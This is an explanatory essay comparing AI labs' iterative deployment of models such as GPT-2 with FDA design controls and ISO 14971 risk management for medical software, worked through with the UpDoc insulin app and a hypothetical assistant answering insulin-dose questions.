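# Iterative deployment at AI labs and design controls for medical software: the safety evidence each produces and what could transfer

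## The two regimes and where they came from

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems and using what the developer learns from each to make it and the next one safer. AI labs apply it to general-purpose models, which they build without fixing a single use in advance. Design controls are the steps and records that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires of companies that design medical devices, which can consist of software alone. The two regimes differ most in when developers gather the main evidence. A lab expects to learn much of what it needs from use after release, whereas a device maker has to write down what the product is for, and test it against that purpose, before selling it.

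The two regimes differ here mainly in emphasis, since labs also test before release and device makers also monitor afterwards. They also differ in who decides whether a product can be released. In a safety update for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) described an internal group that reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations before release. Company leadership then makes the final decision, with oversight from the board. For medical devices of more than minimal risk, the FDA usually decides whether a company can start selling the product.

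### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI withheld that version and published a much smaller one with a technical paper. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that it feared the model would be used for misleading news articles, online impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but thought the delay would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to discuss what such models meant. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

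In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, the gradual release of a family of models with time after each stage to assess the effects. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the February position. Each stage was a larger model. OpenAI had released one with 124 million parameters in February, and it followed with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. (Its first posts gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.) The full model came out on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Staged release now usually means giving access to a limited group first and widening it as evidence comes in.

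Outside researchers supplied much of the evidence between stages. In its August report, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI named four research partners studying disinformation, extremist use, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles, to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. It also reported speaking with more than five groups that had already replicated the model.

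In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published in November, OpenAI cited the small difference in credibility between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. Readers in a Cornell survey had given the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2, meaning train it further on chosen texts, to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

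OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its method was poor at detecting misuse. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the file of trained parameters, can run the model in private, so the developer sees only what others notice and report. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. A developer also cannot take weights back once they are out. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only as a hosted service in 2022. Its weights leaked 12 days later, which eliminated the planned interval between release stages.

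### From staged release to a doctrine

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering its next models through an application programming interface (API). Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's answer. Because OpenAI kept the weights, it could now monitor use, set limits and cut off accounts. After nearly two years of this, it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the first detailed account of what a lab learns from deployment. The first author, Miles Brundage, had also worked on the GPT-2 release.

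Brundage and his colleagues described how OpenAI analysed risks before release, began with a small group of users, ran pilots of unfamiliar uses with a few customers, reviewed what customers were building, and looked back in detail at incidents. The company had prepared for political disinformation, but it stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies.

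For example, OpenAI had capped the length of its model's answers because earlier influence operations had relied on long articles written by people. A pilot with longer answers then showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater danger. Checking that the cap worked as specified would not have revealed this, because the cap did work and the error was in the assumption behind it.

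A device engineer would notice OpenAI's admission, in the same account, that it at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research artifact rather than a product, and therefore filtered toxic material out of its training data less aggressively than it otherwise might have. OpenAI filtered more aggressively for later models, but by then customers were already using GPT-3.

OpenAI generalized from this experience in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is better than a sudden one, and that the way to manage it is a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Other companies held similar views about products. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab", as quoted in the NYU Stern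 Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, contains the fullest statement of the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI wrote that it now expects a series of AI systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, the current system's failures in real use resemble those of the next one, and a lab that releases the current system encounters them while the stakes are lower. Release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI concluded that in this continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It had previously expected AGI to arrive in one jump, in which case a lab could learn little from today's systems about the dangerous one and could only rehearse by treating weak models as if they were strong.

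OpenAI qualified the claim, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might restrict it to trusted users or to a constrained setting. It also has a frontier safety framework, its own policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Still, the argument depends mostly on the premise of steady progress. That premise has to hold for the particular behaviour that could cause harm, because one dangerous ability could arrive quickly even if average progress is steady.

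### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the older way of thinking. By its own account, the company held the model back because it then expected a sudden jump and so treated its systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected in public. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that he called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage said "None of it" had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He worried more about the burden of proof, because he read the post as treating concerns as alarmist unless someone could produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.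 He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

The documents from 2019 mostly bear him out. In its February announcement, OpenAI cited specific misuses and uncertainty about a new capability, and did not appeal to a sudden arrival of AGI. However, the company did not announce the later stages until May, so the release became iterative only after a few months. OpenAI may have accepted part of the correction. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a harsher version of the disputed passage, which called the caution "disproportionate" and said OpenAI "didn't release the model". OpenAI's post now says "outsized" instead of "disproportionate" and has "initially" before "didn't release".

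Whether the caution was warranted is harder to settle. Critics in 2019 thought the danger overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* was among the pieces that defended the decision at the time. The feared wave of misuse did not follow, but nobody knew that in February 2019. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Brundage's defence concerns what was known then. Zvi argued more sharply that iterative deployment exists so that, while developers can still turn the system off, they can test the guess that nothing bad will happen.

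Jack Clark, another member of the GPT-2 team, was more critical. In his newsletter *Import AI* (2024), he wrote that the misuses the team predicted had all occurred, but mostly years later and with much better models. The team had run an experiment on synthetic news but none on impersonation, which made its warnings harder to trust. Clark also suspected that withholding the model had spurred people to replicate it, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. Withholding it could not have limited access for long, because by his rough arithmetic a training run that cost perhaps $50,000 in 2019 cost about $250 five years later. The episode shows that a lab can foresee a harm correctly and still misjudge its timing and scale, which is a reason to want evidence from use. It does not show that waiting nine months was a mistake, since the wait had little downside and produced some useful measurements.

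Critics have also questioned the premise of continuity. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would fit that description. Zvi listed several OpenAI systems, from GPT-3 to the reasoning model o1, that in his view had already brought abrupt changes. He supported iterative deployment at the current margin, provided a lab uses it partly to work out when to stop.

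OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. It counted this as support for iterative deployment, and use did reveal the problem. But tests built on experience with earlier models had missed it, much as Trager's objection would predict.

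Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, went further, telling Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" that no other industry would be allowed to do. Medical devices can test that comparison. Device makers do try unfinished products on people, under an FDA investigational device exemption. But the exemption does not release them from design controls, so they must have written requirements and test records while the trial is still going on.

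### From a manufacturing rule to design controls

The FDA's first rule on good manufacturing practice for devices, issued in July 1978 and effective that December, covered production rather than design. It addressed whether a factory reliably made the device that the company had specified, so a company could comply fully and still make thousands of copies of a bad design.

Device recalls showed the need for design controls. The FDA studied the recalls of 1983 to 1989 and attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind them to design faults. A later study of software recalls put the share of design-related errors above 90%, and the usual error was a failure to validate the software before routine production. Congress authorized design controls in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. The FDA included them in a revised regulation, the Quality System Regulation, which it published in October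 1996 and which took effect in June 1997.

The current version is the Quality Management System Regulation, or QMSR, in force since 2 February 2026. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), it adopts the international standard ISO 13485 by reference, so that US requirements line up with those of other regulators. Where the standard conflicts with the US statute or the rules under it, US law prevails. ISO 13485 uses the phrase "design and development" for what American engineers still call design controls. It sets out the work in nine steps:

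1. Planning: the maker lays out the stages of the project, who is responsible for each, and which reviews and tests each stage needs.
2. Inputs: the maker writes down what the device must do, including its performance, its safety and its usability, in terms that someone can test.
3. Outputs: the designers produce the specifications, code, drawings and labelling, in a form that allows comparison with the inputs.
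4. Review: at planned points, people from the functions concerned examine whether the design can meet its requirements, and record what has to change.
5. Verification: the maker checks that the product meets its written requirements, using methods and acceptance criteria chosen beforehand.
6. Validation: the maker checks that the product meets its users' needs in its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which the maker offers it.
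7. Transfer: the maker confirms that production can reliably turn out the design, which for software includes making sure that customers receive the version that passed the tests.
8. Changes: before altering the design, the maker assesses the effect on function, safety and intended use, repeats whatever tests the change calls for, and approves it.
9. File: the maker keeps the records that show all of this happened, including the record of every change.

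In practice a team moves back and forth between these steps. The difference between verification and validation matters most for what follows. An insulin dose calculator that applies the formula in its requirements without error passes verification. It still fails validation if patients enter a glucose reading in the wrong unit because the screen does not make the unit clear. OpenAI's cap on answer length had the same kind of fault, and OpenAI discovered it when customers were already using the system.

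The records matter because an inspector can ask for them. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026) describes how inspections changed with the new rule. Investigators now choose what to examine based on the risks of the manufacturer's products. A first routine inspection covers at least 22 regulatory requirements. Most later ones can be much shorter, covering as few as one requirement from each of six areas, two of which are design and change control. Failure to assess a design change for risk before making it is one of the findings that can lead to the most serious inspection result, which signals official action.

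The FDA also ended its policy of not reviewing companies' internal audit reports, which was meant to let firms look hard for their own faults without showing inspectors where to find them. According to NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026), a summary from the testing and certification organization, the agency can now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. Companies may write less candid audits as a result, and the same concern would apply to any regulator that demanded a lab's internal safety reviews.

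### Marketing pathways and the legal boundary

Design controls govern how a company develops a device. The FDA separately grants permission to sell the device through three main routes, depending on the device's risk and on what is already on the market. Many of the lowest-risk devices need no such permission.

The most common route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the "predicate". The two must share an intended use, and differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device less safe or effective.

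De Novo classification is for new kinds of device that have no predicate and carry low to moderate risk. The FDA decides whether a set of controls can give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If it decides they can, it creates a new category, and later makers can use the device as their predicate.

Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The maker has to supply scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective, not just that it resembles an older product.

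The routes also differ in how closely the FDA examines the design process before the first sale. The FDA normally inspects the manufacturer before granting premarket approval, but it does not normally do so before a 510(k) clearance. Clearance is therefore not proof that an FDA inspector visited the company and reviewed its design file before the device reached patients. After any of these decisions, a significant change may require a new submission unless the FDA has already authorized that change in a predetermined change control plan.

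All of this applies only to devices, and US law defines a device largely by its purpose. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA therefore regulates products with a medical intended use, not AI models as such. Laws on general-purpose models are separate. A company can build a regulated dose calculator on a language model while the model's developer sells the same model to programmers and novelists with no duty to the FDA.

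In a hypothetical case, a general-purpose assistant offered for writing, coding and everyday questions receives a million questions a week about insulin doses. Its developer practises iterative deployment and has never described the assistant as a medical product, but many of the people asking will inject the dose it gives them.

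## Defining what the system is for

A device maker starts with a statement of intended use and turns it into requirements testers can check. The developer of the hypothetical assistant has no such statement for insulin, so its staff have no agreed standard for judging whether an answer about a dose is good enough.

### From a purpose to requirements

UpDoc makes an app that adjusts insulin doses, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 (K253281). According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the app is for adults with type 2 diabetes and gives them insulin instructions "based on a healthcare provider-specified treatment plan". Patients need a prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

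Each part of that statement leads to a testable requirement. The requirements in the table are illustrative, except for the symptom lock, which UpDoc described in a summary that FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter.

| Part of the intended use | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with type 2 diabetes | The software blocks a plan for anyone under 18 or with type 1 diabetes | Try to enrol such patients |
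| A plan set by the doctor | No dose exceeds the maximum in the plan | Enter readings that would push the dose past the maximum |
| Readings reported by voice or text | The stored value and unit match what the patient reported | Play recordings whose correct values are known |
| Safety rules for symptoms | A symptom outside the plan locks dosing, and the app tells the patient to seek medical attention | Report a symptom that the plan does not cover |

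A broader statement needs more evidence, and sometimes a different kind. If UpDoc dropped the words about the doctor's plan, the software would have to choose a safe treatment for each patient by itself. Software tests could not show that it chose well, so the company would probably need clinical studies.

Each additional use also requires more testing. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for one use therefore takes about 3,000 tests without an error. Those results are weak evidence about a second use in which errors would have other causes. A maker that claimed 50 such uses would need about 150,000 error-free tests to show the same rate for each, and a general-purpose model has no fixed number of uses.

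### What the FDA cleared

UpDoc is designed to make only a narrow medical decision. The doctor uses a web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose, and the blood glucose target. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing them in or by talking or chatting with a component called the UpDoc Agent. The software calculates the next dose from the doctor's settings.

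The same inputs always produce the same dose, and the change plan that the FDA authorized for UpDoc requires the calculation to remain deterministic in this way. Unless the doctor decides otherwise, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%. The software can raise a dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can lower a dose daily, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the doctor or another healthcare provider.

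UpDoc used d-Nav as its predicate, an insulin dose calculator from Hygieia that the FDA had cleared in February 2019. Both products calculate the next dose for an adult with type 2 diabetes from a doctor's instructions and recent glucose readings. Patients using d-Nav enter their readings on a keypad, and the software does not ask about symptoms. UpDoc added the conversation and the symptom lock. The FDA classes both as drug dose calculators, under a regulation first written for lung function calculators. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, notes that this regulation lacks the detailed controls found in many newer ones.

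In its decision summary, the FDA described the software documentation as suitable for a product whose failure could seriously affect patients. The documentation included requirements traceable to the intended use, verification and validation protocols, a risk analysis and cybersecurity measures. UpDoc also ran human factors studies, which test whether typical users can operate a product without dangerous mistakes. The participants were clinicians and patients with varying experience of technology and of managing diabetes. The FDA concluded that they could use the app safely, but its summary doesn't include how many people took part or what errors they made.

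The FDA entered "Not applicable" under the headings for non-clinical performance and clinical studies. UpDoc's summary lists software, cybersecurity and human factors tests as non-clinical, so the first entry cannot mean that the company did no non-clinical testing. UpDoc stated that it had performed no clinical testing.

Clinical evidence exists for similar products. NIH (2024) reported that physicians changed only two of d-Nav's 1,734 prescriptions in a pilot study. *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance* (Muoio) described a randomized trial of d-Nav with 181 patients.

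UpDoc's founders had also tested a voice-based system for adjusting insulin in a trial at Stanford. Patients who used it reached their best dose sooner and controlled their glucose better than patients on standard care, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). The trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the models UpDoc reportedly used later. The trial supports the idea of carrying out a doctor's plan by conversation, but it did not test the current software.

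The FDA could accept so little new clinical evidence because the dosing task was already familiar. UpDoc mainly added a new way to collect data, which brings its own risk. Innolitics argued that when dosing is deterministic, the main danger from a language model is that it extracts the wrong facts. Suppose a patient says, "It was 180 last night and 95 this morning," and the model records 180 as the morning reading. The calculator will then correctly calculate a dose from the wrong reading, although the limits on each adjustment reduce the harm.

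### The language model missing from the record

UpDoc (2026) announced its product in June as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". Neither the FDA's decision summary nor the company's summary mentions a language model; they refer only to a "Conversation Service" and to data entry by voice or chat. An outside reader therefore cannot learn from them which model UpDoc uses, what instructions it receives or how often it misinterprets a patient's input.

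The FDA may not even regard the product as generative AI. In September, a Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI-enabled device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) had reached the same conclusion two weeks before UpDoc's announcement.

The disagreement may be about definitions. In 2024 the FDA described a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and its staff may not think a model that only collects data qualifies. Or the version described in June may differ from the one cleared in December. Innolitics raised that possibility on the day of the announcement, although the law firm McGuireWoods, in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, connected the announcement to the December clearance. The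 public documents are consistent with either explanation.

A system card names the model and reports capability scores, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and safeguards. It does not usually define a medical purpose, the patients who should not use the model, or the dosing error rate the lab would accept. UpDoc's public record covers the purpose, the excluded patients and the limits on dosing, but contains no test scores. However, FDA reviewers saw the documentation behind that record, whereas a system card is often the most detailed account anyone outside the lab receives. Somebody judging the hypothetical assistant would need both the model details found in a system card and the defined use found in a record like UpDoc's.

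### Behaviour specifications as requirements

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is among the closest things a lab has to a set of design inputs. One way to judge it is against ISO 13485, which requires design inputs to be complete, unambiguous, testable and mutually consistent.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, was fairly concrete about medical topics. It told models to give information without giving regulated advice, keep any disclaimer short and suggest that the user speak to a professional. A tester can check for a short disclaimer, but two testers could easily disagree about whether a worked dose calculation is information or advice, so the central instruction would fail the test for ambiguity.

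OpenAI has since moved further from detailed rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), it reorganized the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. This is sensible for a general-purpose product, since nobody can write a rule for every request, but it makes the document harder to test against because a word like "care" doesn't define what counts as a pass.

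The values can also conflict. A user who asks how many units to inject clearly wants a number, but a wrong number could kill. A device team would have to resolve that conflict in writing before testing began, while a model trained on broad values has to resolve some of it during the conversation.

A lab could still use its behaviour specification as a source of precise requirements, just as device engineers normally derive design inputs from broad user needs. For the hypothetical assistant, the value of harm minimization might lead to this requirement: "Before giving a number of units, the assistant confirms the type of insulin, the unit of the glucose reading and the maximum dose set by the user's doctor. If any of these is missing, it gives no number." A tester can write conversations that each leave out one item and count the failures. The team can then record which value the requirement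 serves and which test covers it.

The lab would have to repeat this work for each serious use, and it could choose where to start from its usage data. It would also have to decide how much failure to tolerate. Engineers can expect corrected deterministic code to pass the same test every time, but a language model may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. A requirement for the model therefore needs a maximum failure rate and a description of the conversations to which that rate applies.

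### Disclaimers and known uses

Labs also try to limit medical use through their terms. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services to provide tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The user is responsible for following this policy, whereas a design input would set a requirement for the product itself, such as not to suggest a dose when no doctor has set a plan.

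A dedicated health product brings a lab closer to a defined use. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI announced a separate part of ChatGPT where people can connect medical records and wellness apps. It said the service is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. It also reported that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. In October 2025, as the law firm Steptoe noted, OpenAI disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Given these figures, OpenAI cannot treat conversations about health or suicide as unexpected.

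The law is less clear on whether a disclaimer can exclude a known use. Under the FDA's rule, 21 CFR 801.4, intended use refers to the maker's objective intent, which the agency can infer from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Since 2021, the rule has also protected the maker of an authorized device from being found to intend another use solely because it knows that healthcare providers use the device that way. That protection does not directly cover the maker of an unauthorized assistant whose users are patients.

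Congress has excluded some health software from the definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service lists software for administration, healthy lifestyles unrelated to disease, patient records, and moving or displaying data. Some decision support is also excluded, but only if it advises a health professional who can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. An assistant that gives insulin doses directly to patients fits none of these exclusions, so the developer's legal position rests mainly on never having offered it for that purpose.

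That position appears to hold for now. Commercial chatbots do not currently fall within the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. The outlet also reported that the glucose sensor company Dexcom added generative AI wellness recommendations to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024 and said the recommendations needed no premarket submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the outlet that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

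A disclaimer is much weaker as a safety measure. In the invented example, if a million people a week ask about insulin doses, some will still rely on the answers after reading a sentence that tells them not to. A developer that wants to exclude the use has to build the exclusion into the assistant and test it. Refusing also carries a risk, since a person who gets no answer may guess. The developer might do better to have the assistant decline to give a number but still explain how to reach a pharmacist or recognize an emergency.

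### The FDA's two-axis grid

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper issued on 18 August 2026, bears on both problems, the breadth of a conversational product and the value of a disclaimer. It contains 26 questions on risk, testing, monitoring and related subjects, and the agency took comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The agency stressed that the paper was not draft or final guidance, proposed no change in policy and did not address whether the FDA had the legal authority to do what the paper discussed.

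The FDA proposed judging each function of a product on two axes. One is the activity that the function performs, with four positions that Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for a person's risk of future heart disease.
- **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
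- **Action under the supervision of a health professional**, which could include starting a set of clinical orders.
- **Fully autonomous action**, in which the software acts without that supervision.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, so an autonomous action can be less risky than advice if an error would do less harm. In the FDA's examples, as reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, and advice on adjusting basal insulin, the slow-acting background dose, ranks high.

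In the FDA's view, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should" or "recommend". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive. This concerns the risk of software that is already a device, and does not mean that a weak disclaimer turns a chatbot into one.

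Three functions of the hypothetical assistant show how the grid works. The placements are inferred from the FDA's examples.

| Function | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the difference between long-acting and rapid-acting insulin | Non-directive information | Moderate or higher, because a user who confuses the two could inject the wrong one |
| Telling a user how many units to inject tonight | Action-directing information | Severe, because too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death |
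| Changing the settings of a connected insulin pump without a clinician's approval | Fully autonomous action | Severe, with little chance for anyone to catch the error |

Only the third function involves controlling another medical device. Hall Render gives this as a case where an AI agent could itself meet the legal definition of a device. The developer could remove that function by not connecting the assistant to pumps. Separating the first two functions is harder, because a conversation can begin with an explanation and end with a dose instruction. The FDA is therefore considering assessing conversations as they would realistically develop. As an invented example, suppose that 800,000 of the assistant's million weekly questions begin as requests for an explanation, and that 5% of those conversations end with a dose instruction. A developer who classified them by the first message would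 miss 40,000 dose instructions a week.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three questions the FDA did not answer: which functions count as devices, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, and how the regions relate to the existing risk classes. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, thinks the omissions are deliberate but that the grid probably reflects the agency's current thinking on these questions.

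*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Lenz argued that acceptance criteria should come from design inputs, and that the FDA did not discuss how a maker should write inputs for a product whose outputs vary. She thought that question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. Labs therefore cannot copy a finished method from device regulation.

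Lenz also compared the two axes to the probability and severity of harm, which device makers estimate under the risk standard ISO 14971. The comparison works only loosely for insulin. UpDoc's dose instruction and the assistant's would arguably fall in the same place on the grid, since both tell a patient how much to inject and a serious error in either could be fatal. But UpDoc follows a doctor's plan that limits each dose change, while the assistant may lack information about which insulin the person takes. A wrong dose is probably much more likely from the assistant, and its developer would have to estimate that probability separately.

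## Building the risk file

A device maker's risk file records the device's hazards, risk estimates, controls and remaining risks. The estimates cover, for example, how likely a wrong dose is and how much damage it could do. FDA notes that the QMSR now specifically requires risk management, and makers usually follow the standard ISO 14971. The standard's third edition (ISO, 2019) defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. ISO reviewed and confirmed this edition in 2025, so it is still current.

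ISO wrote the standard for medical devices but noted that makers of other products can use the same process. The developer of the hypothetical assistant could therefore build a risk file for insulin questions without first deciding whether the assistant is a medical device.

### From hazard to harm

The work starts with a plan that includes the criteria for acceptable risk. A team that set the criteria after seeing its results could choose ones it had already met. ISO requires objective criteria but leaves the acceptable level to the maker. BSI, the British standards body, explains in a guide to ISO 14971 that senior managers set the policy behind the criteria, and that writing the criteria into the plan helps the maker judge the remaining risks objectively.

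The team next describes the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the maker did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. Such misuse can be deliberate. In the invented example, users ask a million dosing questions every week, so the developer would have to analyse those questions even if its terms forbade personal dosing advice.

The team then traces how each hazard could injure someone. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as false information about a dose. Suppose a user with a rapid-acting insulin pen asks how many units to take tonight without naming the insulin. The assistant assumes it is long-acting and answers 30 units. These events lead to a hazardous situation, in which the user relies on the number without checking it. Harm follows if the injection lowers the user's blood glucose so far that they lose consciousness.

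IMDRF (2025), a forum of device regulators from several countries, explains in its guidance on medical software that software hazards are often delayed, inappropriate or wrong information. The harm can be indirect, since a person or another product has to act on the information first. The risk file should therefore include late answers about insulin as well as wrong ones.

A dose that is too low can also cause serious illness, but in a different way and with a different probability. BSI advises makers to assess such cases as separate risks. It also warns against analysing only the worst outcome, because a milder but much more frequent harm can be the larger risk.

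### Five serious harms a week

For each hazardous situation, the team estimates the severity of the harm and its probability. BSI describes an optional way to split the probability:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The following figures for the assistant are invented:

- Users ask 1,000,000 insulin-dose questions a week.
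- The assistant answers 1 in 1,000 wrongly, which makes 1,000 wrong answers.
- Users act on 1 in 20 of the wrong answers without checking, which makes 50 hazardous situations.
- Of those, 1 in 10 causes serious harm, which makes 5 serious harms a week.

Here P1 is 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 20,000 questions, and P2 is 1 in 10. Their product, P, is 1 in 200,000.

The developer has to decide how to express this result. BSI notes that makers can state probability per use, per device, per hour or within a population. One serious harm in 200,000 questions might count as "remote" on a scale designed for a device that a clinic uses a few times a day. At the assistant's scale, the same risk injures about 260 people a year. A developer with very many users should probably limit both the risk per question and the number of injuries per year, because growth in use could multiply the injuries without breaching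 the per-question limit.

A new kind of product also has no precedent for setting its limits. Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, interviewed five people who deal with risk in AI products. One of them, a data scientist at a device company, explained that a novel AI device may have no earlier device to compare it with and no agreed level of accuracy. The manufacturer then has to devise its own method, which regulators may disagree with. Five interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but the assistant's developer would face it.

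### Controls and their side effects

ISO 14971 ranks controls in order of preference. The manufacturer first tries to make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot arise. If that is not possible, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as a barrier or an alarm. Information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training, comes last, so a disclaimer is the least preferred kind of control. UpDoc's limit on how far a single adjustment can change the dose is a protective measure.

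The next table applies one control to each link in the invented chain, leaving the other links as they were.

| Link | Control | Invented effect | Serious harms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that get a dose | The assistant gives no number unless it knows the insulin, the glucose unit and the doctor's maximum | 200,000 questions get a dose instead of 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | A fixed calculator does the arithmetic | Errors fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000 | 1.25 |
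| Wrong answers acted on unchecked | A warning tells users to check with a pharmacist | Unchecked use falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 25 | 4 |
| Unchecked use that causes serious harm | The software blocks doses above the doctor's maximum, so the remaining errors are smaller | Serious harm falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50 | 1 |

If all four controls worked independently, they would leave 0.04 serious harms a week, or about two a year. They probably would not be fully independent, because the calculator and the block both use details that the user types in, and one mistyped maximum could make both fail. The maker has to verify that each control is in place and works, and the team would also need to test the controls together.

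ISO 14971 also requires the maker to check whether a control creates new risks. In the example, declining to give a number in response to 800,000 questions a week prevents four serious harms, or one for every 200,000 refusals. Some of the people refused will guess a dose or skip it. If this seriously harms more than 1 in 200,000 of the people refused, the control does more harm than it prevents. The developer cannot detect this harm by counting wrong answers, because that count leaves out refusals.

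### Residual risk and benefit

The risk that remains after controls is the residual risk. The team compares it with the criteria in the plan and adds controls if it is too high. Suppose the developer had set a limit of one serious harm per 10 million questions, or 0.1 a week. The original assistant's risk would be 50 times the limit. With all four controls, the assistant would meet the limit, provided the controls were close to independent.

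When further control is not practicable, the maker may weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit, using data and published research. BSI explains that if the benefit is too small, the maker has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it. Even when each risk is acceptable on its own, the maker must weigh all of them together against the benefits of the intended use, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

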